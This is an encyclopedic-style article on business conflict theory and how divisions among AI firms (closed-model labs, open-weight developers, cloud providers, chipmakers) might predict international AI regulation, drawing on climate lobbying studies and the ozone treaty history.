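# Divisions within industry as a predictor of international regulatory agreements on AI

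## The theory of business conflict and the firms that make AI

Business conflict is disagreement among firms or sectors over a public policy because it affects them differently. In international political economy, the field that studies how economic interests and relations between states shape each other, the phrase also names a theory. Its proponents argue that a united industry can usually block an international rule or make it ineffective, but that a divided one often cannot, because governments and campaigners can find allies among its firms. Scholars developed the theory in studies of tariffs, foreign investment and military intervention, and later applied it to environmental treaties.

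Artificial intelligence (AI) looks like a natural next case for the theory of business conflict. A few companies build the most capable systems, and they disagree openly about how governments should regulate AI. If the theory is sound, what they disagree about could help forecast an international regulatory agreement on AI, meaning a commitment between governments to control what firms or states may do.

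Both halves of the claim have exceptions. Robert Falkner, the political scientist who has done most to apply the theory to treaties, describes one from the talks on the 1992 United Nations climate convention. Nearly every large firm involved opposed mandatory emissions cuts. In *Business and Global Climate Governance* (2009), he credits the firms with keeping binding targets out of the text, but they could not prevent the convention itself.

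### How governments reach an agreement, and where firms can stop it

An international agreement usually starts when a government or an international body puts a problem on the agenda and proposes a rule. Delegations then negotiate a text, and states sign it. For most treaties, signing signals an intention to join but does not yet bind the state. Ratification does, and many constitutions require the legislature's approval first. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must consent before the president can ratify a treaty. Many treaties also take effect only after a set number of states have ratified them. Each state then has to enforce the rule at home by passing laws, paying inspectors and punishing firms that break it. A political accord, such as a joint declaration by heads of government, skips ratification, so it is faster to conclude but also easier to abandon.

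Firms can intervene at almost every one of these stages. Before the talks begin, they know more than officials do about what is technically possible and what it would cost, so they can influence which options officials consider feasible and narrow the choices available to negotiators. Falkner calls this technological power. During the negotiations, firms lobby delegations for weaker wording, exemptions or later deadlines. At ratification, a national industry with allies in the legislature has a chance to undo what the diplomats agreed. Falkner reports that business lobbying delayed or prevented ratification of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate in several countries, including the United States. Even a ratified treaty depends on companies to invest and innovate in the direction it sets, and it has little effect if they delay.

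The sequence favours opponents, because they can block a treaty by winning at any one stage, and they can choose the stage and the country where they are strongest. A split in an industry may therefore be enough to get a treaty through negotiation but not through the one legislature that matters. A political accord passes through fewer stages, so a hostile faction has fewer chances to stop it.

### Three views of business power

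How much a split should matter depends on how business gets its way in the first place, and scholars disagree about that.

Pluralists treat business as one lobby among many. As the British social scientist Andrew Blowers summarises their view, firms compete with consumers, workers and environmentalists for access to decision-makers in a relatively open system, and government balances their claims. Pluralists accept that business may have more money than its opponents, but they think it has the same kind of influence.

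Structuralists think business conflict theory overlooks the main source of firms' influence. Governments depend on firms for investment, employment and new technology, so an official who expects a rule to drive investment away may drop it before any firm lobbies against it. This influence, which firms have whether or not they lobby, is called structural power. On this view, a public dispute between two companies changes little as long as officials still fear that regulation will damage the economy.

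Neo-pluralists accept that business has a privileged position but argue that it is often divided and does not always win. Falkner argues that researchers should establish case by case whether an industry is united, rather than assume it. He says the same of structural power, which in his account produces results only when particular firms act on it. States' own authority limits business power, as do campaign groups, which can easily attack a company's legitimacy, but conflict between firms limits it most of all. Falkner quotes the political scientist Philip Cerny, who wrote of the actors with the most resources that "They predominate, but they do not necessarily control."

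He does not claim that firms are always fighting. Companies dislike open conflict and try to smooth over their differences, and they tend to succeed when a policy affects most of them equally. Regulation divides them more than most policies do because it rarely affects them equally.

Suppose the five largest AI developers split three to two over a treaty that would require a licence to train very large models. None of the three views would predict the outcome from that count alone. A pluralist would compare the money, access and allies on each side. A structuralist would ask which companies control the investment that finance ministries worry about, and would expect those companies to prevail even if they were outnumbered. A neo-pluralist would consider both factors, and also whether any government or campaign group had joined forces with the firms in favour.

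### From Lindblom to Falkner

The neo-pluralist position goes back to the American political scientist Charles Lindblom, whose *Politics and Markets* (1977) argued that business differs from other interest groups because governments cannot order firms to invest and have to induce them to. Lindblom was writing about domestic politics, and scholars of trade and finance extended the position to international politics.

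Frieden (1988), in *Sectoral conflict and foreign economic policy, 1914–1940*, used divisions between economic sectors to explain why the United States stayed out of the League of Nations and raised its tariffs after emerging from the First World War as the leading economic power. Internationally minded and nationally minded interests fought over foreign policy for twenty years before the internationalists prevailed, and Frieden faults other historians for overstating how united American business was. Milner (1988), in *Trading Places*, argued that a firm's preferences depend on its position in the world economy. In her account, the American market stayed fairly open in the 1970s despite severe import competition, partly because many firms by then exported, manufactured abroad or traded among their own foreign subsidiaries, which made protection too costly for them.

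The theory got its name a little later, in 1991, when Gibbs proposed a "business conflict" model in *The Political Economy of Third World Intervention*. Gibbs used it to argue that the Congo Crisis of the 1960s was more a contest among Western interests for the country's minerals than a Cold War confrontation. *Power And Profits* (Cox, 1994) found that divisions among business groups affected American economic policy towards Central America. Two years later Cox edited *Business and the State in International Relations*, which presented business conflict as an alternative paradigm for all of international relations, with chapters on subjects as different as the Vietnam War and the machine-tool industry.

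Gregory Nowell had already published a history, *Mercantile states and the world oil cartel, 1900-1939* (1994). His chapter in Cox's volume explained what each main theory of international relations implies for research on business, and Falkner cites it for the term "business conflict". Falkner cites a 1995 article by Skidmore and a 1996 chapter by Skidmore-Hess for the approach as a school, which he calls the "business school model". Skidmore-Hess's chapter, *Business conflict and theories of the state*, asked what the model could add to theories of government, and credited it with paying closer attention to conflicts within the capitalist class than pluralists or Marxists had.

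Falkner then applied the theory to international agreements rather than foreign policy, and added campaign groups as actors in their own right. He distinguished conflicts between international and national firms, between technological leaders and laggards, and between companies at different points in a supply chain. His 2008 book, *Business power and conflict in international environmental politics*, tests the approach on ozone depletion, climate change and agricultural biotechnology.

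This research is less useful for forecasting than it seems. Frieden, Milner, Gibbs and Cox mostly explained what one government did, usually the American one, and a change in American policy is at best one of several things an international agreement requires. Falkner's work addresses agreements directly, but it rests on three cases from a single field, and he interpreted them when much of the outcome was already known.

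Jansen (2017), in *Business Conflict and Risk Regulation*, disputes the argument that conflict between firms makes a state better able to issue stricter rules. He studied pesticide producers in Costa Rica, where research-based companies wanted stricter application of global guidelines, while generic producers, which sell chemicals whose patents have expired, contested their views. Each side used its own forms of power to bend regulation to its advantage. Jansen thinks researchers should look instead at the divisions within the state. His case does not refute Falkner, who never claimed that a split guarantees stricter rules, but it does mean that evidence of a divided industry is not automatically evidence that a stricter rule is coming.

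### What the AI companies sell

Since a rule affects firms through their businesses, the useful way to sort AI companies is by what they sell.

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that define how it responds. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines and alter it. OpenAI and Anthropic are the clearest examples of closed-model labs, which keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access to the models over the internet. An open-weight developer publishes the weights and cannot recall the copies afterward. Open weights differ from open source because the developer may withhold its training data and attach conditions that are not allowed for open-source software.

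Chinese companies dominate this second business. Without two new American releases, from Meta and the start-up Reflection, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have outranked the best Western one in October 2026, according to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026). The leading Chinese developers include Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, Zhipu, which makes GLM, and DeepSeek.

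Keeping weights private does not fully protect a model. A developer can still use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and uses the answers as training material. This requires only access to the stronger model, which closed-model labs sell.

Cloud providers rent out computing power in data centres to the labs and to everyone else. Among chipmakers, Nvidia and AMD design the processors that AI runs on, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures processors for other companies. The largest and most varied group is companies that only use AI, from banks to hospitals. They buy access to closed models or run open ones themselves, and they care more about price and reliability than about who builds the best model.

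Four of the biggest companies in the industry belong to several of these groups, and all four also use AI heavily in their own products.

| Firm | Closed models | Open weights | Cloud | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini | Gemma, a family of smaller models | Google Cloud | TPU |
| Microsoft | MAI | Phi, a family of smaller models | Azure | Maia |
| Amazon | Nova | Specialised models such as Chronos, for forecasting | Amazon Web Services | Trainium |
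| Meta | Muse Wonder | Muse Spark Open | Data centres mainly for its own products | MTIA |

This overlap makes it harder to infer a company's position from its group. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all offer Meta's open model for download on their cloud platforms, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). A treaty that restricted open weights would remove a competitor to Google's Gemini, but also a product that Google offers on its cloud platform. Falkner advises researchers to break an industry down to the level of the firm, but for companies like these even the firm may be too large a unit, because its divisions have conflicting interests.

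### How open Meta still is

Meta made its name in AI by publishing the weights of its Llama models, and many people still think of it as the leading American champion of openness. By late 2026 that was only partly true. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights. Constantin also noted that the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but not frontier models. In mid-October Meta unveiled Muse Wonder, its strongest model line, and kept it closed. Lambert judged it roughly level with OpenAI's and Google's best models at the time.

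A few days later, on 15 October, Meta did publish the weights of a model, Muse Spark Open. It has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Lambert thinks it is most likely the older Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, and he ranks it behind the best Chinese open models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Meta now keeps its most advanced models closed and publishes the weights of slightly weaker ones.

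Meta says it released the model because it wants everyone to have access to the best models and because open weights help safety research advance. The first reason is hard to reconcile with its decision to keep Muse Wonder closed. Meta also has a commercial interest, since the licence requires companies that earn more than $20 million a month and deploy the model to make a separate agreement with it. Lambert notes that other open-weight developers use similar clauses to collect a share of the revenue when someone else sells access to their models. The licence conditions also cover the model's outputs, so it is legally unclear whether another developer may train on them. Meta could therefore lose from a rule against open weights, but like the closed-model labs, it now has a reason to want limits on distillation.

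## How a rule divides firms

Suppose a group of governments agrees that every paint factory must fit a filter to its chimney. Factories that already have one pay nothing, while those with old chimneys have to rebuild them. The factories with the biggest bills raise their prices, cut production or close, and their customers go elsewhere. The company that makes the filters gets more orders, and the company that sold solvent to the closed factories loses a buyer. Competitors in countries outside the agreement pay nothing and can undercut every factory inside it. The same rule therefore benefits some firms and harms others, and firms that foresee this have reason to take different sides while governments are still negotiating.

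### Three lines of division

An international firm has to follow the rules of every country where it sells, so replacing them with one common rule can save it money. It also gains if the common rule raises costs for competitors based in countries with laxer standards. A national firm gets neither benefit and usually worries more about imports, so it is more likely to oppose an international rule. Falkner found this division in the ozone talks, where globalised chemical producers accepted international limits well before many of the domestic industries that used their products. Differing rules within one country can also lead a firm to want a common rule. Drahos reports in *Breaking ranks* (2025) that Dominion Energy, an American company with an interstate pipeline business, argued in 2019 for a national standard on methane leaks because the states' rules differed so much.

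But exposure to foreign markets does not always make a firm more likely to support a treaty. Genovese (2019) argues that heavily polluting firms in sectors with a lot of trade may be less able to absorb the cost of climate rules. An exporter whose competitors are outside the agreement, for instance, cannot easily raise its prices to cover the cost. Falkner allows for this, since he expects international firms to back a rule only where it gives them a competitive advantage.

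A stricter standard can shift sales towards a technological leader if it raises the leader's costs by less than its competitors'. It may also create a market for a technology that would not otherwise have been profitable. In Colorado, the electricity company Xcel Energy opposed a renewable energy requirement that voters approved in 2004. It then found that the requirement hurt its biggest competitors far more. These were older gas plants, which were less efficient but could bid low prices because they had paid off their construction costs. Xcel gained market share, and in 2007 it joined the successful campaign for an even stricter requirement. *The Enemy of My Enemy* (Kennard 2020) uses this case to introduce a wider study of climate lobbying.

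One firm in a supply chain may pay to meet a rule while another gets the credit. Supermarkets in Europe and North America have generally backed stricter food standards because their business depends on shoppers' confidence. Their suppliers have to meet the standards, which small producers in developing countries have found expensive. Falkner adds that supermarkets in Europe led the way in refusing to stock genetically modified food, which biotechnology companies and North American farm exporters wanted them to sell. Sometimes firms along the chain disagree only about price. The United States' decision to lift its restrictions on crude oil exports set oil producers, who could now sell at world prices, against refiners, who had benefited from a captive supply.

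### Adding up a firm's gains and losses

A firm can belong to several of these camps at once, so it helps to put the effects into one sum:

*Net gain = sales won from rivals + new demand + savings from a common standard − compliance cost − lost sales*

Every term is measured in profit per year. Sales won from rivals are the part of competitors' added costs that becomes the firm's business. New demand comes from customers who buy because of the rule, perhaps because they now trust the product or need it to comply. Lost sales include purchases customers delay or abandon, and orders from buyers the rule drives out of the market.

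In an invented example, a large AI developer and a small one rent computing power from the same cloud provider. A new agreement requires every developer to pay for independent safety tests, which cost each one $40 million a year regardless of how many customers it has. The small developer makes a profit of $30 million a year, so the tests would leave it with a loss of $10 million a year, and it closes. The large developer takes over many of its customers, which adds $35 million to its profit because it has already built its model. It gains another $10 million from customers whom the tests reassure, and saves $15 million because the agreement replaces separate tests in several countries. After subtracting $40 million for the tests and $5 million for the launches they delay, the large developer gains $15 million.

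The cloud provider pays for no tests, but it loses $12 million of profit on the small developer's orders. It recovers only $8 million from the large developer, which buys more and negotiates lower prices.

Now suppose the governments exempt small developers. The small developer stays open and gains $3 million from customers who will not wait for the large developer's delayed launches. The large developer still pays for the tests but wins no customers from its rival, and its lost sales rise to $8 million. The cloud provider keeps both developers as customers and earns an extra $1 million from the computing power the tests use.

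| Profit, $ million a year | Large developer | Small developer | Cloud provider | Large developer, small firms exempt | Small developer, small firms exempt | Cloud provider, small firms exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales won from rivals | +35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| New demand | +10 | 0 | +8 | +10 | 0 | +1 |
| Savings from a common standard | +15 | 0 | 0 | +15 | 0 | 0 |
| Compliance cost | −40 | 0 | 0 | −40 | 0 | 0 |
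| Lost sales | −5 | −30 | −12 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Net gain** | **+15** | **−30** | **−4** | **−23** | **+3** | **+1** |

The exemption reverses all three positions. The large developer goes from likely supporter to likely opponent, although its own obligations have not changed. A government that adds such an exemption to calm small firms may lose its most powerful ally in the industry.

The outcome also depends on how much the small developer earns, which outsiders rarely know. If it earned $45 million a year instead of $30 million, it could pay for the tests and survive. The large developer would then win none of the small developer's customers and would lose $20 million a year even without the exemption.

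The example assumes that building a model costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs little. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) describes the AI industry this way and concludes that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. Serving customers has become more expensive since then, because developers now sell agents that can work for hours on a single task. But a flat testing cost still favours larger firms, because $40 million is 40 cents per user for a firm with 100 million users and $40 per user for a firm with one million.

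### Raising rivals' costs

The large developer in the example gains from a rule that costs it $40 million because the rule hurts its competitor more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983) developed the idea for antitrust law in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. The familiar worry in that field was predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. They argued that a firm does better by raising its competitors' costs, because it does not have to lose money first and it profits even if they survive, since firms with higher costs produce less. They noted that a compulsory product standard, for example, may shut out competitors while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

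Their model has one dominant firm, which sets the price, and many small firms, which accept that price and produce until one more unit would cost more than it brings in. If a rule raises the small firms' cost of producing an extra unit (their marginal cost), they produce less and the price goes up. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. How far the price rises depends on the dominant firm's market share, σ, and on two elasticities, which measure the percentage response to a one per cent change in price: ε for customers' demand and ε_s for the small firms' supply. The dominant firm gains if

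*rise in its own average cost < rise in small firms' marginal cost ÷ [1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × ε_s)]*

If the dominant firm has half the market, ε is 0.5 and ε_s is 1, the divisor is 2. A rule that adds $10 a unit to the small firms' costs then raises the price by $5, so the dominant firm gains if the rule adds less than $5 a unit to its own costs. If customers were twice as sensitive to price, the price would rise by only $3.33, and the dominant firm would have reason to support fewer rules.

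A flat fee for testing doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer, so by itself it gives no firm a reason to produce less or charge more. But Hviid and Olczak (2015) showed in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that such a fee can still increase a firm's profit if it drives a competitor out. In a standard model of competition, three identical firms might each earn 9 before fixed costs, while two would earn 16 each and four would earn 5.76 each. If fixed costs are 7, three firms survive with a profit of 2 each, and a fourth would lose money by entering. Suppose one of the three persuades the government to adopt a rule that raises every firm's fixed costs to just over 9. Three firms can no longer all cover their costs, so one leaves, and the other two make almost 7 each. The firm that lobbied for the rule more than triples its profit, even though it pays as much for compliance as any other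 firm.

This works only if the lobbying firm is sure to be among the firms that stay in the market. Hviid and Olczak argue that its rivals will expect it to stay, since a firm that planned to leave would have no reason to raise everyone's costs first. For a historical case of lobbying against rivals, they cite Oster's 1982 study of American brand-name drug makers, who pressed in the 1970s for regulation that would disadvantage producers of generics.

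### Evidence from an American climate bill

Kennard asked whether firms really do support climate rules because those rules burden their competitors more. The study starts from a model of two firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. A rule of strictness *r* adds *r*/*F* to the cost of each unit, where *F*, which Kennard calls green capital, is high for a firm that can adapt cheaply. A firm's profit works out as

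*(α + rγ)² / 9, where γ = 1/F(rival) − 2/F(own)*

and α stands for the size of the market. Profit rises with stricter regulation only if γ is positive, which requires the firm to have more than twice its rival's green capital. In other words, the rule has to add less than half as much to its unit costs as to its rival's. A slight advantage is not enough, because the firm pays the extra cost on everything it makes but gains only from the sales that shift towards it.

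With more than two firms, the required advantage depends on how many competitors the rule covers. If the rule covers *M* domestic firms in a market of *N* firms, a domestic firm gains when its green capital is at least *N*/(*M* − 1) times the average of its domestic competitors' (Kennard uses the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low values). With five domestic firms and three foreign ones that the rule doesn't cover, the multiple is 8/4, or two. Kennard was modelling a national law, but the same formula suggests how a treaty could change firms' positions. If a treaty bound all eight firms, the multiple would fall to 8/7, or about 1.14, and a firm with a modest advantage might move from opposing regulation to supporting it.

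Some firms would support a national law but oppose a treaty. Kennard shows that a company that buys its components abroad can gain from a national law because the law raises costs only for competitors that buy at home. A treaty that covered its foreign suppliers would remove that advantage. A firm's support for national regulation is therefore weak evidence that it would support an international version.

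Kennard tested the theory on the American Clean Energy and Security Act, a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions and let firms trade permits. The House of Representatives passed it in June 2009, but it never became law. The bill split companies within the same industry. The aluminium producer Alcoa was among the bill's most vocal supporters, while its competitor Noranda threatened to move to Mexico. Kennard started with 8,216 publicly traded American firms in 276 industries and counted a firm as a supporter if it reported lobbying on the bill and publicly endorsed it. Kennard estimated the bill's cost to a firm's competitors from the share of them in postal areas where electricity generation relied on coal more than the median. A second measure used the share in areas with coal reserves.

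Both measures of competitors' costs predicted support for the bill. A firm one standard deviation above the average on either measure was more likely to support the bill than a firm at the average, by about 70 per cent of the base rate. Support was rare, so this is a large proportional change in a small probability. The estimates come from logistic regressions, which relate a yes-or-no outcome to several factors at once. Kennard's appendix gives coefficients of 23.81 for competitors' reliance on coal power (standard error 8.81) and 3.47 for their closeness to coal reserves (standard error 1.20). The firm's own costs, measured in the same two ways, had no statistically significant effect.

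That last result supports the theory well, but the data have weaknesses. Gaps in the records cut the samples to 531 firms for coal power and about 2,700 for coal reserves. When Kennard corrected for rare events, the coefficient in the smaller sample hardly changed, but its standard error rose to 12.38, leaving the coefficient just short of the usual threshold for significance. The result in the larger sample remained significant. Kennard also warns that the estimates are correlations, and nearby coal is only a rough guide to what a firm would have paid.

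At least about 35 per cent of the firms that lobbied on the bill supported it, according to the appendix's estimate, so industry was clearly divided, but the bill still failed. In Kennard's model, a compromise that gives free permits to a lagging firm lowers the average cost of regulation, which should help a bill pass. But it also narrows the leading firm's advantage, so that firm lobbies less, and in some cases the final rule is weaker as a result.

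### When firms oppose, support or hedge

A firm that expects regulation anyway will compare a proposed rule with whatever else governments might adopt, rather than with no rule at all. In *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, Meckling (2015) identified four typical strategies, based on how a rule would affect a firm and how much regulatory pressure the firm perceives.

| | Firm sees little pressure for regulation | Firm sees strong pressure for regulation |
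|---|---|---|
| Rule would harm the firm | Opposition | Hedging |
| Rule would benefit the firm | Non-participation | Support |

A firm hedges when it accepts that a rule is coming and works to make it cheaper, instead of fighting it or backing it outright. The large developer in the invented example loses $23 million a year when small firms are exempt. If it blocked that rule, governments might adopt a harsher one that would cost it $60 million. If it thinks the chance of that is above 38 per cent, it does better to accept the milder rule, and to an outsider it would then look much like a supporter.

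Meckling examined the model using the creation of the European Union's Emissions Trading Scheme, and the oil companies' history fits it fairly well. After governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, BP and Shell could no longer prevent climate regulation in Europe, so they lobbied for emissions trading, which they expected to cost less than taxes or direct limits. ExxonMobil and Chevron had a realistic chance of stopping ratification in the United States and kept fighting. Around 2008, Chevron and ConocoPhillips joined a coalition that wanted a national trading scheme. The Supreme Court had ruled the year before that the Environmental Protection Agency could regulate greenhouse gases under existing law, so companies could face regulation even without a new scheme.

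In 2017, while the Trump administration was dismantling climate rules, ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips, BP and Shell helped to found a group that campaigned for a carbon tax starting at $40 a ton. *Big Oil and Climate Regulation* (2020), which recounts this history, attributes their support not to hedging but to their growing investments in natural gas, which would take customers from coal if carbon had a price. This is plausible, but the companies had other motives too. The plan would have replaced federal regulation of stationary sources of carbon, and until 2019 it included protection from lawsuits over past emissions, which cities were then bringing against several of the companies. Those terms look a lot like a hedge. Supporting the tax also carried little risk, because Congress was unlikely to pass it.

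The motive matters to a forecaster because a hedger's support should fade when the threat of regulation fades, while a beneficiary still wants the rule. Drahos observed this with a federal rule on methane leaks from oil and gas sites, which the Obama administration introduced, the Trump administration repealed and the Biden administration restored. Drahos drew on 71 confidential interviews and internal company documents. Under Obama, more than thirty companies publicly opposed the rule or asked for a weaker one, and none publicly supported federal regulation. Twelve companies came out in favour during Trump's presidency, beginning with ExxonMobil, BP, Shell and Equinor. The industry's main trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, followed in 2021 under Biden.

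The trade association's change of position looks like hedging, since it came after federal regulation began to seem inevitable. Hedging doesn't explain why the twelve companies broke ranks, because they did so just as federal regulation was becoming less likely. By then leaks had become cheaper to find and repair, and some of the companies had already reduced theirs. Investors were also pressing them to act, and state rules were multiplying.

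### Why a division may stay hidden

Firms can have opposed interests for years without knowing it. Falkner points out that such a conflict matters politically only once companies have identified how a rule affects them and built a strategy around it. The utility Xcel campaigned against a requirement that turned out to benefit the company, and changed sides only after seeing the results. AI companies may find it even harder to predict how a rule will affect them, because an international agreement could take years to negotiate and their products change within months.

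Companies that do see the difference may keep quiet for the sake of their allies. Several oil and gas companies privately told officials or trade associations that they favoured federal methane rules under Obama, but none would say so publicly. They needed the same allies on other issues, and those that broke with the common position on particular provisions got calls from other chief executives or were excluded from trade association meetings. One executive told Drahos, "We had our opinion, but we also wanted to be a team player too." Many also feared that any sign of support would lead to stricter rules than they could accept.

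Firms likely to gain from a rule may have less reason to lobby than firms likely to lose. *Doing it for the firms?* (Lastra-Anadón, 2023) found that climate lobbying in the European Union came mostly from high-emission companies and those based in countries with looser rules, with little sign of lobbying by firms that stood to gain. The paper is a very preliminary draft and uses companies' emissions and home countries to infer what they wanted, so its evidence is suggestive at best. Still, the pattern fits Meckling's model, which predicts little lobbying from firms that would benefit from regulation but see little prospect of it. An industry can therefore look more united against a rule than it is.

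A firm's position on a rule can depend on its owners as well as its costs. Finnegan and Meckling (2026), in *Fighting the Future*, found that the American firms most exposed to short-term investors opposed climate policy more than other firms did. Compliance costs come before the benefits, and short-term investors may sell before the benefits arrive. Two companies with the same total in the sum above could therefore take opposite positions.

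Executives may also support a rule because they believe in it, and this is hard to distinguish from self-interest when both motives lead to the same position. If the large developer calls for compulsory testing, its leaders may sincerely fear untested models and also expect to take over a competitor's customers. Exempting small firms might not reveal which motive matters more, even though supporting the rule would then cost the company $23 million a year. If the company turned against the rule at that point, its leaders could argue, perhaps sincerely, that a safety law that leaves some developers untested is a bad law.

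## How a division leads to an agreement, and where it stops short

When a few companies publicly support an international rule, several other things must still happen before it takes effect, and governments control most of them.

| Step | How it helps | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Some firms break ranks | A company in the regulated business admits that it could comply | Allies press it to keep quiet, or the threat of regulation fades |
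| The claim that the rule is impossible or ruinous loses credibility | Officials can defend the rule at home | The dissenting firms are too small, or too unlike the rest, to settle the question |
| Governments and campaigners gain business allies | They learn what industry could accept, and opponents inside government lose support | The allies want a much weaker rule, or lobby badly |
| Negotiators accept binding terms | Legislatures have a text to ratify | Firms in another major country stay united behind their government |
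| Legislatures ratify | Governments can pass and enforce laws | Opponents concentrate on the one legislature they can win |
| Firms comply | The rule has its intended effect | Substitutes are missing or expensive, and illegal supplies are cheap |

If each of the six steps had an 80 per cent chance of happening once the previous one had, all six would happen only 26 per cent of the time. The steps also don't always come in this order. For example, a company may split from the rest of its industry because it already expects governments to agree.

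The early steps worked in a shipping case. In 2008 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, decided to cut the sulphur limit for ships' fuel from 4.5 to 0.5 per cent, starting in 2020. A study of 166 archived documents, published by E-International Relations, found that INTERTANKO, a tanker owners' association, had left a united shipping coalition and pushed for a strict cap. Some governments were also threatening to act alone, so the agency had a reason to prove that it could regulate. The study draws on a "tipping point" model by the political scientist Irja Vormedal, who argues that a concrete proposal moves firms from opposition to hedging, and that the remaining opponents give way once open resistance becomes too risky. The ozone talks followed this pattern fairly closely, but in the climate talks the American opponents never gave way.

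### The ozone layer: an industry united, then divided

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foams, and to clean electronic circuits. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone, the gas that shields the ground from harmful ultraviolet radiation. The companies that made and used CFCs disputed the theory, paid for research and asked American officials to wait two or three years before regulating. DuPont, which had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, warned that the industries involved employed over 200,000 Americans.

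DuPont's customers were the first to break this unity. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and other large consumer brands followed. The American government then phased out most of these uses, while European governments refused to. American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the global market. They had too many factories for the remaining demand and could not raise prices in real terms for more than a decade.

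In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the restrictions to other uses. DuPont helped to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users, to oppose the proposal. The lobby was hardly needed, because new scientific reports lowered the predicted loss of ozone from more than 10 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont then stopped funding its search for substitutes. Its scientists had identified several, but all were too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs.

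British scientists reported in 1985 that ozone over Antarctica was thinning dramatically every spring. The following year, EPA officials said publicly that only an immediate 85 per cent cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from accumulating in the atmosphere. CFC use was growing again, and when two DuPont scientists put that growth into the atmospheric models, they found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. DuPont's management accepted their advice to hold production at existing levels.

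In its statement of 26 September 1986, DuPont, the largest CFC producer, still saw no immediate hazard, but it supported a treaty to limit worldwide emissions. It also estimated that alternatives could reach the market in volume in about five years, given the right incentives. This contradicted opponents of regulation, who had long argued that nothing could replace CFCs.

DuPont's stated reason was that scientists could not say what rate of growth was safe, but it also had a commercial interest. CFCs were making little money, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and only a few large companies would be able to make them. Customers had no reason to buy the substitutes while CFCs were freely available, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. It also risked little, since CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue in 1987.

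Accounts differ on how far DuPont acted alone. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, writes that DuPont single-handedly destroyed a united corporate front. But Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont first worked to win over the user industries, and waited to publish until the Alliance, which had about 500 member companies, had announced its own change of position. Much of organised American industry therefore changed position at about the same time, and the serious division was with Europe.

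### American and European producers

European producers suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough in CFC substitutes. They also had a larger market to defend, because they still sold CFCs for spray cans. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, recalled in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that the European Community based its position largely on the data and arguments of a few companies, including Britain's ICI, France's Atochem and Germany's Hoechst. Company executives often served on official delegations, and his team came across a Community instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. The European industry eventually accepted limits on global production, but only limits that left room for growth.

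The change in industry's position mattered in Washington mostly because American companies stayed out of a 1987 campaign to reverse the American position. Some officials in the Reagan administration ran the campaign and also tried to have Benedick dismissed. They argued, among other things, that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Reagan personally confirmed that the United States wanted strong controls.

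The Montreal Protocol, concluded in September 1987, froze CFC consumption at 1986 levels and then, as the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* reported, required a 20 per cent cut by mid-1994 and another 30 per cent by mid-1999. These limits went further than the leading producers had wanted. DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years and still said publicly that the science justified a limit but not an immediate reduction. It supported the treaty anyway, partly because it expected American law to be stricter, which makes it a hedger as well as a beneficiary. Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended.

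### From a 50 per cent cut to a phase-out

The Senate approved the protocol unanimously in March 1988. That month an international scientific panel reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. Its chairman had refused a request to do so only three weeks earlier, according to NJIT's ozone timeline, *Additional Dates of Interest*. Hoechst endorsed an eventual phase-out that December and later set 1995 as its target. The German government then pressed the rest of the European Community to adopt the same date, but the Community agreed instead to end production of the main CFCs by 2000. Like DuPont, Hoechst had little at stake, since CFCs accounted for about 0.5 per cent of its turnover.

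Governments could turn these announcements into law quickly because of an unusual clause in the Montreal Protocol. Two-thirds of the member states can tighten the timetable for a chemical the protocol already covers. The change binds every member state six months after formal notice, including any that voted against it, and no legislature has to ratify it (DeSombre, 2000, *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*). Adding a new chemical still requires ratification. By 1992 governments had used the clause to replace the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out in developed countries by 1996.

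Most of the industries that used CFCs took little part in the negotiations, and afterwards they assumed that chemical companies would find substitutes or that governments would give them more time. Electronics manufacturers had argued that the solvent CFC-113 was essential, and the American military's specifications required CFC solvents. But the solvent was a tiny part of the manufacturers' costs, and they depended on the chemical industry for little else. AT&T and others found different ways to clean circuit boards or changed their processes so that the boards didn't need cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

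Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners had close ties to the chemical producers and waited for them to supply a replacement for ozone-depleting substances. The manufacturers' use of these substances rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990. Carmakers held out even longer. DuPont planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, when 140 million American cars still needed them for their air conditioning. The carmakers lobbied the government, which asked DuPont to continue for another year.

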